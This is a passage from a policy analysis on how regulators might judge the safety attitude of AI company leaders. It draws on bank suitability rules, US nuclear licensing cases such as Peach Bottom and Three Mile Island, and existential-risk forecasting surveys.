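The draft also presumes that directors are honest and of good repute unless there are "objective and demonstrable grounds" to think otherwise. But the supervisor should object to an appointment if the bank has not sufficiently proved that the person is suitable overall, unless the bank can remedy the shortcomings. A candidate with a thin record therefore gets the benefit of the doubt on integrity but, at least on paper, not on skills. A regulator that applied the standard on skills strictly could end up rejecting nearly every candidate to run an AI developer.

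Supervisors have milder options. They can require training, change how directors divide their tasks, or attach conditions. Training can fill a gap in knowledge, but it seems much less likely to teach someone to stand up to a powerful founder. Changing the tasks may be more effective for that problem, for example by giving someone else the decision to release a model.

### What the banks objected to

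EBA (2026) lists seventeen responses to the consultation, which closed on 25 May 2026. Most came from trade associations, and banks have an interest in lighter rules, but some of the arguments are good.

The European Banking Federation, in EBF (2026), complained that the draft goes beyond the directive it is supposed to explain. The directive sets out principles, and the federation fears that long lists of criteria will turn a qualitative assessment into box-ticking. It said the criteria for assessing and reassessing individual directors were likely to become a "compliance checklist", and compared the monitoring of directors' time to clocking in. It also said the draft reflects mistrust of boards and nomination committees, and warned that the rules would make it harder for banks to recruit people with the varied skills they need.

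The worry about checklists applies especially to judgment. A bank can document in an afternoon that a director "is capable of weighing up data". A supervisor who asks for evidence on each of sixteen skills will probably receive sixteen well-written paragraphs and learn more about the bank's compliance department than about the director. Vaguer principles would not solve the problem, because rejected candidates would have little idea of what they had failed. A shorter list that required evidence of actual decisions would be better than either.

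The European Banking Federation (EBF) also argued that knowledge of climate risk should be required of the board as a whole, not of every director. The same dispute would arise in AI. Requiring every director to understand catastrophic risk would shrink the pool of candidates, but requiring it only of the board collectively would allow the most powerful person in the company to lack that understanding.

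The sharpest disagreement concerns former executives. Under the draft, a chief executive who becomes chair of the same bank within three years has a potential conflict of interest that could affect independence of mind. The regulators reason that the new chair may find it hard to oversee decisions he or she made as chief executive. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group replied in ESBG (2026) that having been an executive affects only formal independence. EBF agreed, adding that a former executive's interests are fully aligned with the company's.

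The banks are right that a job title is poor evidence of how someone thinks, and some former chief executives can admit that an old decision was wrong. But revising a decision one has personally defended is harder than revising someone else's, so the situation deserves attention even if it proves nothing about the individual. Alignment with the company also offers little reassurance when the main danger is to outsiders. A founder of an AI developer who moved from chief executive to chair would be a good example of both problems.

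ESBG also thought annual reviews excessive for small banks, and wanted supervisors to reject a candidate for missing information only after the bank had repeatedly failed to supply it. It objected to counting relatives' money laundering convictions against a candidate without evidence that the candidate was involved. Its only comment on the annex of skills, where the regulators try to define judgement, was about which languages directors should be allowed to work in. It seems more likely that savings banks don't expect the annex to make much difference than that they are happy for supervisors to judge their directors' judgement.

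The final guidelines will show how EBA and ESMA respond. As of December 2026 their position is the one in the draft.

### The Dutch approach

The Netherlands has taken the assessment of behaviour further than most countries. Its central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), and its financial markets authority, the AFM, have applied a joint policy rule on suitability since 2012. The rule requires knowledge of the business and its products, as well as "balanced and consistent decision-making" that gives a central place to the interests of customers and other stakeholders. The rule's list of competences closely resembles the annex to the EU guidelines.

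The Dutch criterion improves on the EU definition of judgement by also considering how decisions affect people outside the firm. However, the word "balanced" is ambiguous, because a supervisor who finds a decision unbalanced may have identified poor judgment or may only dislike the amount of risk involved.

DNB also examines boards as groups. In the years after the financial crisis, it set up a team that includes organisational psychologists. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes the team's methods. The team reads documents, surveys and interviews people at the bank, observes board meetings, and compares the results. It looks at how leaders behave, how a board reaches decisions, how its members communicate, and whether anyone feels able to disagree. When the team finds a harmful pattern, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicts, DNB raises it with the bank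 and expects change.

Examining how directors work as a group, as DNB does, would have given RBS's supervisors better evidence than the directors' word that they challenged Goodwin. It also avoids having to decide whether a single person has good judgment. It is hard to show that such examinations prevent failures, because DNB chooses which banks to examine and those banks may change for other reasons.

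Assessing people's behaviour places a burden on them. After the industry criticised how DNB and the AFM conducted suitability assessments, the two regulators commissioned an outside review, which a committee under the law professor Annetje Ottow completed in 2016. The committee wanted a more open process and better safeguards for candidates. A candidate in a suitability interview is in a weak position because the interviewer can end a career on the basis of an impression, and a candidate who argues back may wonder whether this will count as independence of mind or as a bad attitude.

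Interviewers may penalise disagreement, which is a problem for a review meant to find people who resist pressure. Recording the interviews and giving written reasons would help, because another official or a court could then check whether this had happened. An AI regulator would need these protections even more, because people in the field disagree strongly about the size of the danger.

### Whether any of this selects better leaders

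The number of candidates whom supervisors refuse is a poor measure of how strict the reviews are, because a bank that fears a refusal can withdraw its candidate before the supervisor decides. In the draft guidelines, ESMA and EBA tell supervisors to share information about withdrawn applications as well as negative decisions, presumably because a withdrawal can mean much the same thing. Other candidates never apply, because the bank expects them to fail. Even a complete count of refusals and withdrawals would not show whether supervisors had turned away the right people, since nobody can observe how a rejected candidate would have run the bank.

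Researchers have instead studied the directors banks did appoint. Two well-known studies examined whether boards with more financial expertise did better in the 2007–2008 crisis, and their findings appear to conflict.

Harald Hau and Marcel Thum, in *Subprime crisis and board (in-)competence* (2009), collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They scored the boards on education, management experience and financial experience, then compared the scores with the banks' losses. Boards of state-owned banks had much less financial experience than boards of private banks, and banks with boards that scored lower lost more.

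Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied independent directors of US banks in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), measuring risk with both balance sheets and share prices. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk and performed slightly better. During the crisis, they performed markedly worse. The researchers considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and concluded that this did not explain the results.

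Both findings can be true. The German study compares boards with a fair amount of financial knowledge to boards with very little, many of them at banks where politicians held seats. When a board knows so little, more knowledge may well prevent blunders such as buying securities that no director understands. Most American banks in the other study belonged to private shareholders, who stood to gain from risk in good years. Expert directors at those banks may have understood the risks well and helped the bank take more of them. Minton and colleagues regard this as consistent with serving shareholders, given what people knew at the time.

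The German study covers only 29 banks, and expertise was closely tied to private ownership, so it cannot fully separate the effect of a knowledgeable board from other differences between private and public banks. Both studies also rely on results from one crisis, which leaves them open to outcome bias.

Still, the American results make it hard to treat expertise as a proxy for prudence. Expertise helps a board get what it wants, and if the owners want more risk, an expert board may deliver it more efficiently. In the release example, more knowledge could correct leader A's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but it would not change how much A would mind one.

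An AI developer resembles the American banks more than the German ones here. Its leaders probably know a great deal about the technology, and its investors stand to gain enormously from a fast release while bearing only part of any harm. The German evidence suggests that ignorance is dangerous, so a reviewer could sensibly require directors to understand the models they approve. But the reviewer should not treat a doctorate in machine learning as evidence of caution, and would have to look instead at how the candidate had used that knowledge.

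## How US nuclear regulators judged managers' attitude to safety

US nuclear regulators spent much of the 1970s and 1980s asking whether companies that knew how to run reactors safely would do so. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the regulator ask about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications and about "the character of the applicant" (NRC 1981, a memorandum by lawyers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The Act does not fully define character, and the applicant is normally an electricity company, so regulators had to decide how a company can have a good or bad character and how far that depends on the people who run it.

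### Midland: a good plan and bad concrete

In the early 1970s Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, wanted to build two reactors at Midland. Like every applicant, it had to describe its quality assurance programme, the system of checks meant to catch bad design, materials and workmanship. A licensing board approved the construction permits in December 1972. The board thought it only had to decide whether the programme would satisfy the rules if the company carried it out. It thought the regulator's staff should judge whether the company would do so.

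Local opponents appealed, and they had evidence of poor quality control. Consumers Power had started some work early under an exemption. Government inspectors who visited in autumn 1970 found workers misusing the vibrators that settle wet concrete. Quality inspectors at the pour did not promptly spot or correct the mistakes. The site's laboratory was also testing and sampling the concrete improperly.

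In *Consumers Power Company (Midland Plant, Units 1 and 2)* (1973), three members of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, which reviewed licensing decisions, rejected the licensing board's narrow approach. "No QA program is self-executing," they wrote, so a quality assurance programme that looks thorough on paper is worth very little until people carry it out. They considered "managerial attitude" just as important as technical qualifications, meaning a willingness, "indeed, desire", among the responsible officials to follow the programme to the letter. Inspectors could still enforce the rules later, but the members thought this no reason to grant a licence, just as the presence of police on the roads is no reason to license a driver who offers no reasonable assurance of obeying the traffic laws.

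The members also avoided outcome bias. The structures already built at Midland seemed sound, and a witness for the regulator's staff called the lapses typical of the industry. The Appeal Board accepted neither point as an excuse and attributed the structures' soundness to "pure luck or happenstance". The same scepticism might have helped people who admired RBS's purchase of NatWest.

The Appeal Board could have refused the permits but chose to impose conditions instead: a report on the state of the work already done, the names and qualifications of the quality staff on site, and a monthly account of lapses and the reasons for them. These conditions make neglect easier to see, which is perhaps the most a condition can do, but they don't change anyone's attitude.

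They did not fix the problem. In a later ruling, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board called the plant's construction history "surfeited with quality assurance difficulties". In December 1979 NRC, which had taken over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, modified the permits after quality checks on the soil under the plant broke down. *NRC Staff Further Supplemental Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Paton, Hassell and Wilcove, 1984) describes what followed. Paton, Hassell and Wilcove were arguing a position as lawyers for NRC's staff, but by then the company largely agreed with it.

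In July 1981 James Keppler, who ran the NRC regional office responsible for Midland, testified that he was confident Consumers Power would carry out its programme effectively. By April 1982 he was questioning whether the company could "do the job". An inspection late that year, mainly of the emergency diesel generator building, found a significant breakdown in quality assurance. In March 1983 Keppler said he would not rely on the company's programme without outside overseers. Consumers Power abandoned the unfinished reactors in 1984.

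Keppler had better access than most suitability reviewers could expect, and his prediction held for about nine months. He testified repeatedly that NRC did not know the root cause of the company's failures, despite trying to find out. Poor results are evidence about attitude, but incompetence could explain them equally well, so NRC could not say whether Midland's managers were unwilling to follow their programme or were trying and failing.

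### The South Texas test

The fullest attempt to define character came from a project to build two reactors near Bay City, Texas. Houston Lighting & Power led the group building the plant and hired Brown & Root to design, build and manage it. Over about six years, NRC carried out more than seventy inspections and investigations and issued more than forty notices of violations or broken commitments. A special investigation that ended in February 1980 identified 22 violations and confirmed that people on the project had harassed and intimidated its quality inspectors. NRC proposed a $100,000 fine and ordered Houston Lighting & Power to show why safety-related construction should not stop.

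The five-member commission at the head of NRC then asked for an early decision on whether this history disqualified the company from operating the plant. Its September 1980 order described two failings, either of which could be enough to deny a licence. They were "abdication of responsibility", which meant leaving too much of the construction to the contractor, and "abdication of knowledge", which meant failing to keep informed about the work. NRC's lawyers found a precedent in broadcasting, where a court had held that a radio station could lose its licence for selling off its airtime and losing track of what it broadcast.

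Under the South Texas order's idea of abdicating knowledge, not knowing could itself be disqualifying, at least where the company ought to have kept itself informed. By that standard, a chief executive might not be excused for never hearing that a model behaved strangely in testing, even if that seems less blameworthy than hearing and doing nothing. A reviewer can therefore assess whether a leader notices hazards without having to prove what the leader privately believed.

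A licensing board set out how it would judge character in March 1984, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board's *Houston Lighting & Power Company (South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2)* (1985) approved its approach the following February. The test worked like this:

1. Competence and character are separate. Competence covers staffing, resources, organisation and the quality of management. Character calls for a more subjective assessment.
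2. A character trait counts only if it has a "nexus", or connection, to the standards that nuclear and environmental law set for building and running a plant.
3. The evidence about character is the company's record of compliance, its response when NRC finds violations, and its candour with the regulator and others in the case.
4. Steps the company has taken to reform count in its favour, because a licence depends on a prediction about how it will behave.

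NRC's lawyers had disagreed with the first step because they thought nobody could separate competence from character, since a company's character shows in how capably its managers run it. Midland partly supports their view, because NRC never worked out whether competence or character was lacking there. But the distinction is useful in practice, because more engineers and a better organisation chart can fix a lack of competence, while a company that lies to its regulator needs a different remedy.

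The nexus test protects applicants from having to answer for everything a regulator dislikes about them. An executive's rudeness would count only if it affected reactor safety, for example by stopping engineers from reporting cracks. The NRC's lawyers had proposed a similar test, partly by analogy with Supreme Court cases on who may become a lawyer. They suggested that truthfulness, reliability and willingness to follow the regulations were connected to running a reactor.

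They stressed candour because the NRC could not inspect everything and relied on companies for accurate information. Drawing on broadcasting cases, they argued that a company's concealment often matters more than what it concealed. The licensing board also accepted that deliberate dishonesty might justify refusing a licence without examining any later reform.

The company's opponents, Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, objected most strongly to counting its later reforms in its favour. They argued that its conduct up to 1980 was the best guide to how it would run the plant, and that a serious enough failure should disqualify it whatever it did afterwards. The Appeal Board replied that NRC's own rules allow for mistakes by builders, who must report and correct the significant ones. It would be odd to require corrections and then ignore them. But the opponents' argument also has some force,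 because a company facing the loss of a multibillion-dollar plant has a strong reason to behave well until it gets the licence, and good behaviour under that pressure is weaker evidence of how it will act afterwards.

The same group wanted the licensing board to assess the company's foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values, which comes close to a test of safety judgment. Foresight and perception would help a leader notice hazards, judgment would help weigh them, and resolve would help the leader act under pressure. The licensing board replied that this would only replace one label, "character", with many, and that the qualities were too abstract to be useful. The Appeal Board found no fault with this reply and added that the licensing board had considered these qualities where they bore on safety standards.

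The regulators' approach is understandable, because a reviewer can start reading a company's responses to seventy inspections right away, while an instruction to look for "resolve" gives no more guidance than one to look for character. But the three kinds of evidence reveal dishonesty and neglect better than they reveal bad judgment about a danger that no rule covers.

Houston Lighting & Power passed provisionally. It had admitted most of the findings, paid the fine and replaced Brown & Root. The licensing board found no basis so far for concluding that the company's character or competence ruled out an eventual licence. The Appeal Board settled the test but left the final verdict open, because the licensing board still had to hear evidence on a consultant's report about Brown & Root's engineering and on the company's performance since the first hearings. Abdication of knowledge could have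 been grounds for refusing the company a licence, but NRC eventually licensed both reactors, which began commercial operation in 1988 and 1989.

### Restarting Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 severely damaged the plant's Unit 2 reactor. Unit 1, next to it, was undamaged and already shut down for refuelling. The NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut down until a public hearing established that the operator, Metropolitan Edison, could run it safely. *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (Stapleton, 1985), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the six years that followed.

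In March 1980 the commissioners asked the licensing board three broad questions about management: whether the company had enough staff and resources and a suitable organisation, whether the accident raised doubts about management's competence that the board had to resolve first, and whether the company could run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2. They also told the board, more specifically, to hear what NRC's inspectors thought of the managers, compare the plant's violations with those of the rest of the industry, and consider whether any manager's actions during the accident revealed a deficiency.

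The commissioners expected 60 days of hearings. The board held 155, and the record grew to more than 100,000 pages.

The board reopened the hearings because operators at Unit 1 had cheated on tests. In February 1984, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to falsifying measurements of leaks from Unit 2's cooling system before the accident. Opponents of the restart wanted hearings on what this showed about the managers. The commissioners refused in February 1985 and allowed the restart three months later.

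The commissioners relied heavily on the fact that most of the people in charge had been replaced. A new subsidiary of General Public Utilities, the parent company, now ran Unit 1. Of its twelve senior officers, eight had joined after the accident, and three of the other four had never been connected with Metropolitan Edison. The commissioners reasoned that if the people likely to have falsified the tests no longer held responsible jobs at Unit 1, the falsification was no longer evidence about the integrity of those who would run it. They opened a separate proceeding on whether to discipline individual employees.

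NRC barred anyone who had operated Unit 2 or supervised its shifts before the accident from holding a responsible job at Unit 1 unless NRC approved. The ban also covered several more senior posts, but it exempted one named manager fully and another partially. By the end, NRC had imposed 155 conditions on the restart. The ban depended on where people had worked, so it would exclude an innocent shift foreman along with a guilty one, but NRC did not have to decide what each of them had known.

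Chairman William Kuhns and president Herman Dieckamp stayed at the parent company. The federal prosecutor had said there was no indication that either man knew of the falsified tests. But Dieckamp had reviewed the company's reply to a 1979 notice of violations. NRC staff later judged that reply inaccurate and incomplete. Dieckamp had found one of its arguments "kind of thin" but chose not to intervene. The commissioners called this "unwise" but not a significant safety concern.

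A reviewer interested in safety judgment might have spent more time on the phrase "kind of thin" than on the organisation charts. A senior executive saw a weakness in something his company was about to tell its safety regulator, and did not pursue it. A single lapse over a written argument would not show that he was unfit to manage, but it is direct evidence of how he acted on a doubt. Such evidence is rare, even in a record of 100,000 pages.

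The court upheld the restart, finding that the commissioners had acted reasonably and that "proceedings must terminate in outcomes". Judge Adams dissented, arguing that a case this serious required full public disclosure of the charges against management. Replacing people was probably the quickest way to make Unit 1 safer, but it left several of the hardest questions about past managers without a public hearing, even though the inquiry was the most searching that NRC had held into nuclear managers up to then.

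### Peach Bottom: the warnings

NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on 31 March 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had been hearing about the plant's problems for years, most insistently from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which nuclear companies evaluate one another's plants. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded Pate's letter to NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

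Pate was hardly neutral, since his letter makes INPO look far-sighted. But he attached the earlier correspondence, which shows what INPO had said before anyone knew the outcome.

INPO evaluated the plant in December 1984 and found clear signs of decline. At a meeting in early January 1985, its team told the chief executive, James Everett, and the president, John Austin, that managers and supervisors showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work. Plant managers also believed their superiors might overturn any strong action they took.

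Peach Bottom was no better a year later. INPO's team listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them involving how people did their jobs, and put the plant in its lowest category. Only three of the 44 other plants INPO had evaluated in the meantime were rated as badly. When the team presented these results in January 1986, Philadelphia Electric's managers successfully challenged four or five items, and the discussion focused on those. Pate wrote to Everett afterwards that the company was using its knowledge "to defend the status quo". He pointed out that even if a fifth of the findings were wrong, the plant would still have significantly more than most. He predicted that performance would not improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change and told his staff so.

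Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He said that the company had only been trying to help INPO improve its inspections, and that it fully accepted that the plant's management needed significant improvement. He promised not to rest until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

INPO sent a small team back in April. One of its observers watched a technical adviser sneak up on the operator of a running reactor and kick him behind the knee, making his legs buckle. The supervisors who saw it did not correct the adviser.

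The NRC was reaching similar conclusions. It had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for errors by plant staff, and after further mistakes in 1986 it said the operators had a "generally complacent attitude". In its June 1986 assessment, the NRC criticised management for being defensive and doubted whether the people responsible were being held to account. That November, the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

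The same month, INPO told the company that the plant had improved slightly, and moved it up one category. Less than five months later, NRC shut the plant down. An evaluation team had visited in October, and NRC had its own inspectors, but the decisive reports came from inside the plant. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's management what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to NRC.

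Staff interviewed in the company's internal investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The legal reason for the shutdown, given in NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

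### Peach Bottom: the people at the top

Philadelphia Electric's first recovery plan, in August 1987, concentrated on the plant and its operators. INPO, a panel of industry advisers and NRC officials all thought the trouble began at headquarters. On 10 September Austin told Pate that an outside consultant had studied the question and found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems were not unique to Peach Bottom, and assured him that Everett and Austin had been clearly told this some weeks earlier. On 14 September the company told NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but the commissioners did not believe it.

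Pate said explicitly that he was not accusing anyone of dishonesty. He saw the episode as another example of senior management's "inability or refusal to face up to" its problems. This would have been hard to catch with an ordinary integrity check. If Austin was sincere, he had received an unwelcome finding from his own consultant and come away believing the opposite, which is a failure to revise a belief when the evidence changes. Nearly three years of warnings from INPO make that interpretation plausible, though an outsider could reasonably suspect dishonesty.

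Everett's response was no more encouraging in October, when INPO presented another set of findings. He asked, in effect, why its team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his letter of January 1988, Pate described a culture that "down played, rejected, or ignored problems", and said that the highest levels of corporate management had set the tone. Shift superintendents, operators and the plant manager had lost their posts or faced other measures, but apparently nobody at headquarters had. Pate wrote that operators would conclude the company had scapegoated them. He argued that moving the same managers into new positions would achieve little. He called for the company to bring in outsiders and hold people accountable for what they had allowed to develop, but did not name anyone who should go.

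He also asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC.

Austin's covering letter, dated 29 January, said that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". It also said that the chief executive, the chief operating officer (Austin himself) and senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate responses. Four days later the company announced Austin's early retirement, effective 1 March. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1988) describes the change as a response to INPO's letter. Everett temporarily took over Austin's duties.

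Everett was the next to leave, on gentler terms. In March he announced that he would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting on 13 April. According to the press release that Paquette (1988), his successor, sent to NRC, Everett would stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee. He therefore kept his influence after losing his executive job, although INPO had personally warned him for three years. Joseph Paquette came from Consumers Power, which he had joined only in 1986, after it gave up on Midland.

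In May, NRC's regional administrator, Russell (1988), thanked a group of the new executives for coming in to express their "personal commitments" to safe operation and candid communication. Everett had made such commitments too, in January 1986. NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988), later that year, was more informative. It recorded that the company's first response had not acknowledged how deep its problems went, and that the company gave a proper response only after "considerable prodding". It also credited the company with new leaders at every level from shift managers to the chief executive.

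The shift managers had gone through something like a suitability review. When the company chose them, it assessed their "attitudinal readiness" to maintain high standards and their aptitude for management. NRC then checked the results through observation, interviews and simulator exercises, and found that the managers were supervising effectively. This was probably the most direct assessment of individual attitude in the case, but the managers were several levels below the executives whose attitude had caused most of the trouble.

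By October Philadelphia Electric Company agreed with its critics. Its *Report on the Restart Review Panel's Assessment of Readiness for Restart* (1988) listed four root causes of the problems, including corporate management's failure to recognise how serious they were becoming. The board of directors had set up a nuclear committee with its own outside experts.

NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let Peach Bottom restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in NRC's history. Of the 39 control room operators, 24 had been there when the plant closed. Many operators came back, after retraining, to work under a new chief executive. This was almost the reverse of Three Mile Island, where NRC barred the former operators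 of Unit 2 and accepted the parent company's chairman and president.

*Three Mile Island Alert's Testimony* (Epstein, 2019), a chronology by a local campaign group, records that NRC proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators. Everett and Austin retired, but not because NRC had found them unfit, and neither had a hearing at which he could answer Pate's account.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

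The Midland principle applies easily to AI. Like a quality assurance programme, the safety frameworks that California and New York require depend on people to carry them out. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the responsible executives want to do so, and check whether they have done so before.

The agreed standards behind that question are harder to reproduce for AI. Nuclear companies wrote their own quality assurance programmes, but every programme had to meet the same federal criteria, and INPO could compare Peach Bottom with 44 other plants. AI developers largely set the terms of their own frameworks, so a company that promises very little and keeps its promises can appear to have a better attitude to safety than one that promises more and sometimes falls short.

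The NRC also spent 7,393 hours inspecting Peach Bottom between June 1987 and July 1988, roughly the work of three full-time people, although the plant was not running. By comparison, New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. Three Mile Island Alert's *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance* reproduces a summary of an NRC study that recommended more team inspections, more resident inspectors and closer attention to management. Even so, it took six contract engineers to expose what was happening on Peach Bottom's night shifts. California requires anonymous internal reporting at AI developers. If a regulator could see those reports, it might therefore learn more about a developer's leaders from them than from visiting the developer's offices.

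All four of these judgments came after something had gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, a reactor had partly melted. The failures at the other plants, which included bad concrete, bullied inspectors and sleeping operators, were much less serious. They were visible without a disaster, which gives some support to the idea that an observer can detect a bad attitude before it causes serious harm. But reactor staff repeat the same tasks on every shift, so there are many chances to observe carelessness. An AI executive makes far fewer decisions about whether to release a dangerous model. Small lapses, such as skipped tests and late incident reports, might reveal the same attitude, but nobody has shown that they predict how an executive will handle a release decision.

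It is also hard to judge the person in charge from the fact that an organisation is badly run. Philadelphia Electric had a second nuclear plant, Limerick, which ran well, and the company argued that its headquarters therefore could not be at fault. Pate answered that Limerick was an exception, because utilities tend to send their best people to a new plant. He was probably right, given everything else he knew. But any executive with one good plant and one bad one can cite the good one as a defence, and critics can always find a reason to discount it. The same dispute would arise over an AI company with one careful team and one reckless team.

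INPO made the argument easier to settle by giving its findings to Everett and Austin in person, in writing, at dated meetings. Three years later, Pate could show what they had known and when, and could compare Everett's promises with the next year's results. A regulator that sends its findings to an AI developer's compliance department may never learn whether the chief executive ignored a warning or did not receive it.

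## Whether judgment about rare catastrophes can be measured

INPO's inspectors listed 431 deficiencies in a single evaluation at Peach Bottom, but catastrophes are too rare to count this way. An official reviewing the head of an AI developer will usually find that no catastrophe has happened under the candidate's leadership, even if the candidate is careless.

### Sixty years without a catastrophe

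Suppose one leader's choices carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry 5%, fifty times as much. A catastrophe-free year has a probability of 0.999 under the first leader and 0.95 under the second, so each one favours the first leader by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. If the years are independent, these ratios multiply:

| Catastrophe-free years | Odds in favour of the safer leader | Chance that the dangerous leader has the same record |
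|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 | 60% |
| 60 | 20 to 1 | 5% |

A reviewer who initially considers the two kinds of leader equally likely would be only 62% confident that a candidate is the safer kind after ten years without a catastrophe. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about sixty years, which is longer than almost anyone runs a company. If the dangerous leader's yearly risk were 1% instead of 5%, reaching those odds would take about 330 years.

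A single catastrophe, by contrast, would favour, by 50 to 1, the conclusion that the leader is dangerous. This would be stronger evidence than sixty years without a catastrophe, but it would come too late for the reviewer to prevent the harm.

Even these figures overstate how much a clean record shows, because they assume that the risk stays the same. AI models become more capable, and ten uneventful years with weak models are little evidence of how a leader will handle strong ones.

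### A tournament on the end of the world

A reviewer could instead ask candidates how likely a catastrophe is, then compare their answters with those of people who forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute showed how hard that comparison would be when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on political and economic questions over short periods.

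Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups of either superforecasters or specialists, and how the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group. Participants argued again and submitted new forecasts, typically after dozens of hours of work. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments.

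Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other participants would forecast.

Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The specialists put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%.

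Some of the disagreement was about practical obstacles. Sceptics argued that it would be extremely difficult for an AI to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an advanced AI might use biological weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when an embarrassing result was a remote prospect. As evidence, they report that the people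 most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and another said their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive. A reader pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The specialists' median therefore partly reflects who signed up and stayed.

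Reciprocal scoring rewards candidates for knowing what other people think, though a regulator might be drawn to it because it produces a score without waiting for 2100. Superforecasters scored better than specialists because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had discussed forecasts together at length. A candidate who thinks independently could do badly on such a test if nobody else had noticed the same danger.

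### Whether the better forecasters were more worried

Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, which allowed a more direct check. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. If the most accurate participants had also agreed about the distant future, a regulator would have had a reason to trust their estimates over others'.

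The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk. Specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. This counts somewhat in the specialists' favour, but someone can foresee fast AI progress and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

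Despite the near-zero correlations, the better forecasters might still turn out to be more accurate, on average, about the risks they forecast for 2100. But they disagree with one another, so a regulator can't tell from their skill which estimate to use.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An executive who always predicted that nothing would go wrong could likewise build an excellent forecasting record until a catastrophe happened.

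### No agreed answer

More recent surveys have not produced a figure that a regulator could use as the correct answer. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys repeatedly, about catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. So two candidates who answered 2% and 10% might agree about how dangerous advanced AI is and differ only about how soon it will arrive.

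The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. An event of that size is closer than extinction to the scale of harm in New York's law. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A regulator would therefore have more support for requiring leaders to take disasters of this size seriously than for requiring any particular belief about extinction.

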